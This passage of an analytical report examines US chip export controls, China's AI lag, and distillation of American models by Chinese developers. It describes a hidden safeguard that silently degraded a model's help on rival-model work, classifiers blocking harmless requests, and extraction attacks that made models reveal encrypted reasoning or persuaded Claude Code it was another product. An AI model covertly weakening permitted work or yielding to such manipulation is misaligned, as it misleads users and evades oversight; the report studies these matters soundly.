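On 19 November 2026 the United States moved to close the overseas route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. It also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case.

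The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of arithmetic speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take five months on that many. BIS counts data centres that share a workload as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. Unlinked sites could each stay below it, which would help a Chinese company run experiments and serve customers but wouldn't help with a large training run.

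The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see on shopping sites and social media. BIS may struggle to enforce this exemption, because a company such as ByteDance can use the same chips to train language models.

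Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Faisal adds that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The new rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later, but it did not cause the original delay, which one of the sources blamed partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation.

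Doubling the time between releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. When a developer goes from releasing a model every six months to every 12, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six. If every Chinese developer slowed down this much, the average lag would grow by three months. It was 6.2 months from May 2025 to August 2026, so it would reach about nine, the upper figure in Ahmed's forecast. But Chinese developers release models at different times and differ in how much compute they rent abroad, so the national lag should grow by less than Moonshot's. The lag model gives a similar estimate of about two months, because losing all rented compute would cut China's supply by 36% and each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds 3.3 months.

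These forecasts assume that BIS grants few licences and enforces the rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives a bleaker outlook for the developers, because they are losing access to both chips and American models. The earliest market evidence suggests that the rule is having some effect. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun seeking American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. New supply could also have lowered the price.

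### Whether the controls have failed

Chinese models have stayed within several months of the frontier through four years of controls. The lag model predicts a steady lag like this when one side has several times as much compute as the other and both grow at the same rate, so the lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, though many people think it does. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing the actual lag with the lag China would have had if its companies could buy freely. Nobody can observe that second lag, but if the controls halved China's compute, they added about three months to the actual one.

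The controls also took effect later than their official start date suggests. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, as Jin and colleagues note, and Nvidia could legally sell those chips in China until October 2023. R1's success in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers can do under strict controls. Chips last for years, so a company that stocked up in 2023 could still train on them in 2026.

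The controls still had large gaps after 2023. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, 52% of China's compute is either smuggled or rented abroad. The record so far therefore reflects the effect of controls that did not cover, or failed to stop, about half of the supply.

Prices give more direct evidence that chips are scarce in China. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if they could get equivalent chips at home or rent all they wanted. The premium shows that the controls raise costs, but it doesn't show how many months they delay a model.

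Burke, the Futurum analyst, told Osmonbekov that a lack of compute led Chinese developers to forms of attention that use less of it. If so, the controls have slowed China by less than the difference in chips implies.

Export controls are only part of the reason for the gap in compute. In the two years when Chinese companies could buy A100s freely, they bought the equivalent of only 62,000 H100s, although demand was low everywhere at the time. The leading Chinese AI companies have a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not match American spending on chips even if the United States lifted every restriction. ByteDance and Alibaba could spend much more than Moonshot or Z.ai because they have other profitable businesses.

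A stronger objection is that the controls hastened Chinese self-sufficiency. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*. Tom's Hardware gives $7.5 billion for all of 2025, so either sales surged in the last quarter or the two figures count different things. Both figures imply rapid growth. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are starting to be used for training. Chinese chipmakers would probably have sold much less if their customers could have bought Nvidia's best products.

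But Jin and colleagues note that China had already made technological self-reliance a national priority in the Five-Year Plan that began in 2016, before the controls. The controls created demand for Chinese chips while restricting the machines and memory needed to make them, and supply has not kept up. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, to $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Revenue growth isn't the same as growth in computing power, but the comparison fits Epoch's forecast that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia. For now, the controls have probably deprived China of more computing power than they have led it to produce. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese companies learn to make advanced memory and chipmaking equipment in quantity.

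The remote-access rule will make it easier to tell these explanations apart. If a lack of compute has been holding Chinese developers back, and smuggling and renting have hidden the effect, companies that rent heavily abroad should now slow down more than those using domestic chips. If the controls have mainly built up a Chinese alternative, developers should be able to move their largest pre-training runs to domestic chips without falling further behind. The clearest sign of this would be a model pre-trained entirely on Chinese hardware that came as close to the frontier as Kimi K3. Huawei's output would also have to start growing faster than Nvidia's.

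The comparison between companies is necessary because American developers are also tightening their defences against distillation, and either those defences or the loss of overseas chips could lengthen the average lag. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, will be an early case. On Moonshot's usual schedule, it would come out around January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres, so an on-time release would reveal little about how the company manages without overseas chips. A delay until the middle of 2027 would be more informative if developers with domestic chips kept to their own schedules.

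## How distillation transfers capability

Losing access to American models would hurt a Chinese developer only as much as those models' outputs had been helping it. Companies first used distillation to shrink their own models, with full access to the larger teacher model. A rival that buys text through an API gets much less information, but still enough to teach a student model a great deal.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

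Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted a small model that was as accurate as a large one but took less computation to run, so they trained the small model to reproduce all of the large model's probabilities instead of only its top answer. A good image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. These probabilities contain information about which things look alike, which the label "car" leaves out.

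A neural network first computes a number z_i, called a logit, for each possible answer i. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits are 6 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and −1 for "carrot". At T = 1, the probabilities are 98.1%, 1.8% and 0.1%, so the wrong answers hardly affect the student's training. At T = 4, the probabilities are 65%, 24% and 11%.

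Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = (1 − w) · T² · (−Σ_i p_i ln q_i) + w · (−ln r)

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and q_i is the student's, both at temperature T. The student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1 is r, and w is a small weight. The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second pulls the student towards the correct answer, and a developer who doesn't know that answer can leave out this term. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance, because a higher temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student's parameters.

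Hinton and his co-authors tested the method on handwritten digits. A large "teacher" network made 67 errors. A smaller "student" network made 146 after ordinary training but only 74 after learning from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

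The same loss works for a language model, with every possible next token as an answer. But a customer who buys text sees only the token the teacher chose, not the probabilities of the others. For this reason, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through commercial APIs. The student has to learn from the text alone, with a simpler loss:

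L = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

x is the prompt, y_t is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the probability the student gives that token after reading everything before it. This is the loss developers use in pre-training, applied to text that another model wrote. If the teacher was torn between two tokens, 70% to 30%, a single answer shows only one of them, and the student needs many similar examples to learn the proportions.

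### What a developer can collect

Text access still allows several kinds of training.

| What the teacher supplies | What goes into training | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Questions and the teacher's final answers | Style, format and some facts, mostly for similar questions |
| Reasoning traces | Questions, the teacher's written steps and its answers | How to break a problem down and check the result |
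| Records of tool use | Each command, the computer's response and the next command | When to search, run a test or correct an error |
| Grades | The student's own answers and the teacher's marks | Which of its own answers to make more likely |
| Cleaned data and new tasks | Text the teacher has filtered or rewritten, or exercises it has written | Whatever that material teaches, even without the teacher's own solutions |

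Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese developers collected Claude's reasoning and tool use, had Claude grade answers, and sought tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Grading restricts the student model the least, because the student writes its own answers and can find solutions the teacher would not have written. However, the student's developer has to pay for the compute to generate those answers.

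Someone who stole Claude's weights would have the whole model, including abilities nobody had thought to ask about. Distillation instead produces a different model with its own weights, and it transfers only what the collected text shows. The developer still needs a pre-trained model to start from. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer obtains and how much compute it has for training.

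### An example with programming tasks

Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming tasks, each with automatic tests that check solutions. The teacher solves the easier half 90% of the time and the harder half 30% of the time. The developer requests four solutions to each task, or 40,000 in all. Of these, 24,000 are correct, with 18,000 for the easier tasks and 6,000 for the harder ones.

The developer runs the tests and discards every solution that fails. If the tests wrongly accept 5% of the 16,000 bad solutions, 800 of them remain. Of the 24,800 accepted solutions, 97% are then correct, compared with 60% of the teacher's original attempts. The developer then trains the student to predict each accepted solution, token by token, from the task description.

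But the filter also skews the data toward easy tasks, which supply 73% of the accepted solutions. For about 1,200 of the 5,000 hard tasks, the teacher fails all four attempts, so the student's training data has no correct solutions to them. The developer could train the student on those tasks with reinforcement learning, using the same tests to score its attempts.

The teacher model's 40,000 attempts would cost only $20,000 to $50,000. This estimate uses the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects assumes for the kind of data Chinese developers collected from Claude, and the price of $50 per million output tokens that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives for Fable 5. A real data set would be much larger. The accepted solutions would contain 250 to 620 million tokens, while the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an American open model, contained 20 billion.

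### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this conclusion on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

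The imitation models learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. Crowd workers missed many of the errors and rated about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, the models did no better than before the imitation training, and more data of the same kind didn't help.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 synthetic examples of factual questions brought a student model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type. Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model improved broad ability far more than extra imitation data did.

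Their students started from weak base models and learned mostly from ordinary conversations. DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 by fine-tuning six small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, many of them with full reasoning. The student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about 20 times larger. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, the model solved only 47.0%, so learning from a strong teacher's reasoning was far more effective for a small model than trial and error.

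Experiments with even smaller students show how much the written steps matter. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared training on full solutions with training on final answers alone. The table gives the students' accuracy on school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark and harder problems from MATH.

| Problems and training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
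|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, full traces | 30.1% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| School problems, final answers only | 4.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Harder problems, full traces | 8.2% | 15.4% | 44.2% |
| Harder problems, final answers only | 6.5% | 6.8% | 10.4% |

Missing information is probably only one reason for the low scores. Training on bare answers also teaches a student to answer immediately, and a small model rarely solves a multi-step problem that way. The base model also matters. With full traces, the Qwen student beat a Llama student twice its size on both sets of problems.

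American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning or show only summaries, so it matters more in practice how much better full traces are than summaries for training a student. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment by Anthropic. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Vellum, a software company, lists Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. If the test conditions were similar, training on summaries instead of full traces roughly doubled the student's gap to its teacher, from 8 points to 17, but the student could still repair most of the faulty programs.

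OpenAI also found that models learned more from exact traces than from summaries in tests on programming and defensive security, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Both companies benefit from a result that justifies hiding their models' reasoning, but DeepSeek's experience with R1 also suggests that traces are valuable.

### Limits on what a student can learn

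More data from a teacher can make a student worse. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen this many times, and that it happens because new examples interact unpredictably with the rest of the training data. A student may also learn the form of its examples instead of their purpose. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), students trained only on a teacher's reasoning often kept reasoning when the researchers asked for a summary. Including the ordinary request for a summary in the training examples avoided the problem.

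Long tasks are harder to distill because the teacher's records show what to do after the teacher's steps, but the student will make different mistakes. If a student goes wrong on 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99 to the power of 100). After the first error, it may be in a situation that none of the records cover.

Reinforcement learning helps because the student practises on its own attempts, including the bad ones. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's outputs can't replace them. Distillation can still give the student a better starting point.

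A student can still outperform its teacher. Filtering can make the training data more accurate than the teacher's typical attempt, as in the programming example. A developer can also combine several teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models and distilled their averaged predictions into one model the same size as each of them. The student classified 60.8% of short speech segments correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained in the ordinary way and 61.1% for the ten models together.

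The evidence from language models is weaker. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites DeepSeek's R1 paper for the claim that students sometimes surpass their teachers, but none of the six students beat R1 in single attempts on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. The newsletter Interconnects has a better example. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook the larger Claude 3 Opus, which Interconnects attributes largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus. But those versions may have been better than the Opus on sale, and Anthropic had other ways to improve Sonnet in the months between the two releases.

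A student model can most easily surpass its teacher on tasks where a computer can check the work, because the developer can discard the teacher's mistakes and keep training the student after the teacher's outputs stop improving it. Developers have no such check for legal analysis or business advice, so the student is more likely to learn the teacher's errors along with its skills.

### Lost safeguards and inherited traits

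A student doesn't automatically receive its teacher's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that check requests and answers, and they stay on the provider's servers. The training data includes the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests only if the developer makes such requests and keeps the responses. Someone collecting solutions to programming tasks has no reason to do either. The Frontier Model Forum therefore warns that distillation can spread a model's capabilities without its protections.

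A distilled model can be safe if its developer adds safety training. The risk also depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, distilled or not.

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model without appearing in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a student on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. But the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Leading Chinese developers pre-train their own base models, so their models are more likely to inherit visible habits, such as Claude's tone or the way it lays out an answer, than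 hidden traits.

### How providers protect their models

Providers focus on protecting reasoning traces because other models learn the most from them. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning. *Preserved thinking*, by Anthropic, explains that the API returns the reasoning as a "thinking block". The customer's software can't read this block but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can build on its earlier work. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API accepts a block only if the earlier conversation is unchanged, and Claude can read it only if it comes from the account that created it or a linked one.

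OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes protections that combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). These results apply to the attacks OpenAI tried. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence can look stronger than it is if its developers don't specify what kind of attacker they tested it against.

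In June, Interconnects guessed that a company couldn't fully stop such leaks without making its model much less intelligent. GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence against this because it outscored GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, although other improvements could have hidden a loss of intelligence.

A provider that wants to show reasoning can instead alter it to make it less useful for training. In the trace-rewriting experiments, rewritten traces cut the 3-billion-parameter Llama student's accuracy on school problems from 57.7% to 8.6%. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that other, earlier methods of altering reasoning often made the teacher's answers less accurate or filled its reasoning with grammatical errors and odd words.

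Providers also look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. A single request may look harmless, so Anthropic's detection systems also examine patterns of activity across many accounts. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 flagged possible distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. The same fallback applied to requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

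Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new measures had reduced distillers' data harvesting by about 90% to 99%. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It describes the evidence as early and can count only the harvesting it recognises.

The figure also measures the reduction in data rather than in capability. If a developer had been collecting 10 million exchanges, the remaining 1% would still be 100,000, many times more than the 6,000 examples that were enough for narrow imitation in 2023. A cut of this size probably does more to prevent broad imitation than to stop a developer from improving one weak skill. As Anthropic acknowledges, distillers can also turn to other companies' models if those are less protected.

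### What the defences cost

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing to sell trillions of tokens to distillers. Each trillion tokens would have brought in $10 million to $50 million at Fable 5's list prices, and less on cheaper models. Other providers could be tempted to let distillation continue, since distillers are paying customers.

Legitimate developers have to change their software if it edits earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten a long one. They can discard the affected thinking blocks, but Claude then loses that reasoning and may use many more tokens. Classifiers also block some harmless requests. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* puts the share at under 0.1%. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for some blocked requests, so a few customers pay for answers they don't receive.

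Hidden reasoning also makes AI agents harder to supervise. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears there. A summary may leave out that sign, so the customer might discover the problem only after the agent has deleted a file or sent a message.

The most unpopular safeguard in Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, limited the model's help with developing rival frontier models, such as work on pre-training systems, and wasn't aimed at distillation. It could alter a user's prompt or the model's internal calculations without notifying the user, so researchers who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable 5 had failed or Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a classifier like those it used for hacking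 and biology. Interconnects praised the quick change but said it had not fully restored trust.

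## What is known about distillation of American models by Chinese developers

American companies and government agencies have accused eight Chinese developers of collecting American models' outputs, without permission, to train their own models. There is good evidence that most of the eight did so, in some cases on a huge scale. But nobody has published evidence of how much this improved any Chinese model, and many of the exchanges with American models that the accusers counted happened too late to have shaped the best-known Chinese models.

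### Early accusations

OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation since early 2025, around the time of DeepSeek-R1's release. On 12 February 2026 it sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI found suspicious accounts linked to DeepSeek employees and accused DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences. The memo went to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to testimony there by Yusuf Mahmood. In it, OpenAI also accused other Chinese developers and university laboratories of using its models in ways that would help them build competitors.

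According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google said in the same week that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and it blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

Anthropic gave the first detailed figures on 23 February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company OpenAI had singled out, accounted for less than 1% of the total, though it may have taken more from other companies' models. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought Claude's programming and tool-use abilities. Anthropic said that DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models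 to avoid censored topics.

In June Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign. It said operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026).

### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column of the table gives daily averages.

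| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. DeepSeek's two weeks may have been unusually busy, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from them to three months.

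Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies. It said that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a service reselling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that MiniMax ran it to save customers' conversations for training.

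The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added. If Anthropic counted both in the same way, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the June letter. Either the campaign sped up after Anthropic discovered it, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Bans alone didn't stop the campaign. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

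The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a developer collected. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but forwarding requests would also have reduced the load on its scarce chips. DeepSeek also presented Claude's answers as its own to some customers who used its models through programming tools. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for help with its research and engineering. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges ended up in a training set.

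The totals also don't show how much text the exchanges contained. American agencies have described "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests about a thousand tokens per exchange, while Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000. The volume of text could therefore differ more than tenfold for the same number of exchanges.

The forwarding also complicates measuring the lead, because a tester who used Kimi through Moonshot's own service could have received some of Claude's answers and credited them to Kimi. Testers can avoid this by running the published weights themselves. Anthropic reports no case in which forwarding distorted a benchmark score.

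### The American government's accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also doubted how well the copied abilities would hold up. The State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

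On 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models on a large scale. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg hours later that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

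The US government's most detailed statement is a joint advisory of 8 September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese developer, of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They listed the models each company had targeted. Moonshot's list had 18, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also said MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

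The agencies went further than Anthropic by calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The published details support the claim that the companies put a lot of organised effort into distillation, but they don't establish how much of the companies' progress came from it. That would require comparing distillation with their pre-training, their own reinforcement learning and their published inventions.

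The advisory is vaguer about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than ordering them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. It had noticed a few suspicious requests on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a common pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The users had found a way to make the models write out their encrypted reasoning in plain text. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but wasn't sure that all of it was connected.

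### How companies attribute a campaign

A provider can't see inside a Chinese laboratory, so it has to infer distillation from who pays for an account, where requests come from, when they arrive and what they contain. One of these clues is rarely enough, because many people write similar prompts and two strangers may share an internet address. Attribution becomes more convincing when several clues point to the same organisation.

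In its February cases, Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. The accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior employees. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

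The subject of the requests helps distinguish distillation from ordinary use. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one request, it looks like someone is building a training set.

Traffic from a reseller is much weaker evidence. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users generally have to go through an intermediary, whatever they want it for. Many are programmers who want help with their work, including at the AI laboratories Lambert visited. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic found another that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on viruses. Even when a group of accounts is firmly linked to one developer, some of the traffic may come from others. Some of the accounts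 Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Resellers can also hide distillation. A developer that buys saved conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, does not need to contact the American provider. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct collection. Counts based on a provider's own traffic could therefore be too high for some developers and too low for others.

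Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it hasn't published the underlying records. OpenAI published even less about Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to say more "for security reasons". Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed evidence would help distillers avoid detection next time. But without that evidence, outsiders have to trust companies that would benefit from restrictions on their competitors.

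Five developers appear on both Anthropic's September list and the agencies' list: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. This overlap supports the accusations, but less than it would if the two lists were fully independent. The agencies seem to have relied partly on the companies' own reports, since their account of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours matches what Anthropic published in February. They must also have had other information, because they named StepFun, which Anthropic had not, and described the targeting of Google's and xAI's models.

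Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs to train domestic rivals in increasingly sophisticated ways. Such documents can show that the practice is widespread without relying on Anthropic's or OpenAI's word, but they are less useful for checking a particular figure, such as Alibaba's 151 million exchanges.

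### Denials, silence and countercharges

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The government also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models.

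The companies have said very little. None of the six in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to reporters about the June letter or the September report. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to say nothing even if an accusation is false or exaggerated. Still, the companies have not publicly offered another explanation for the traffic.

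In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry. Tian argued that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of distillers less than three months after the article.

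Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic and the agencies accept this. They object to unauthorised collection, and they say the accounts used for it often depended on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. Such fraud and theft would be offences even if everyone agreed that training on a competitor's answers was fair.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since artists, authors and news organisations are suing AI developers for training on their work without permission. This is a serious argument about who deserves sympathy or legal protection, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba or Moonshot collected Claude's answers or how much they gained by it.

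ByteDance, a large Chinese developer, is missing from all these lists. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. The report can't establish that everyone obeyed the ban, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have accused ByteDance of breaking it.

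### From collected answers to finished models

Showing that distillation improved a particular Chinese model requires evidence that its developer collected an American model's answers before finishing its own model, trained on them, and got a better model as a result. There is good public evidence of collection, patchy evidence of training, and almost no evidence of improvement.

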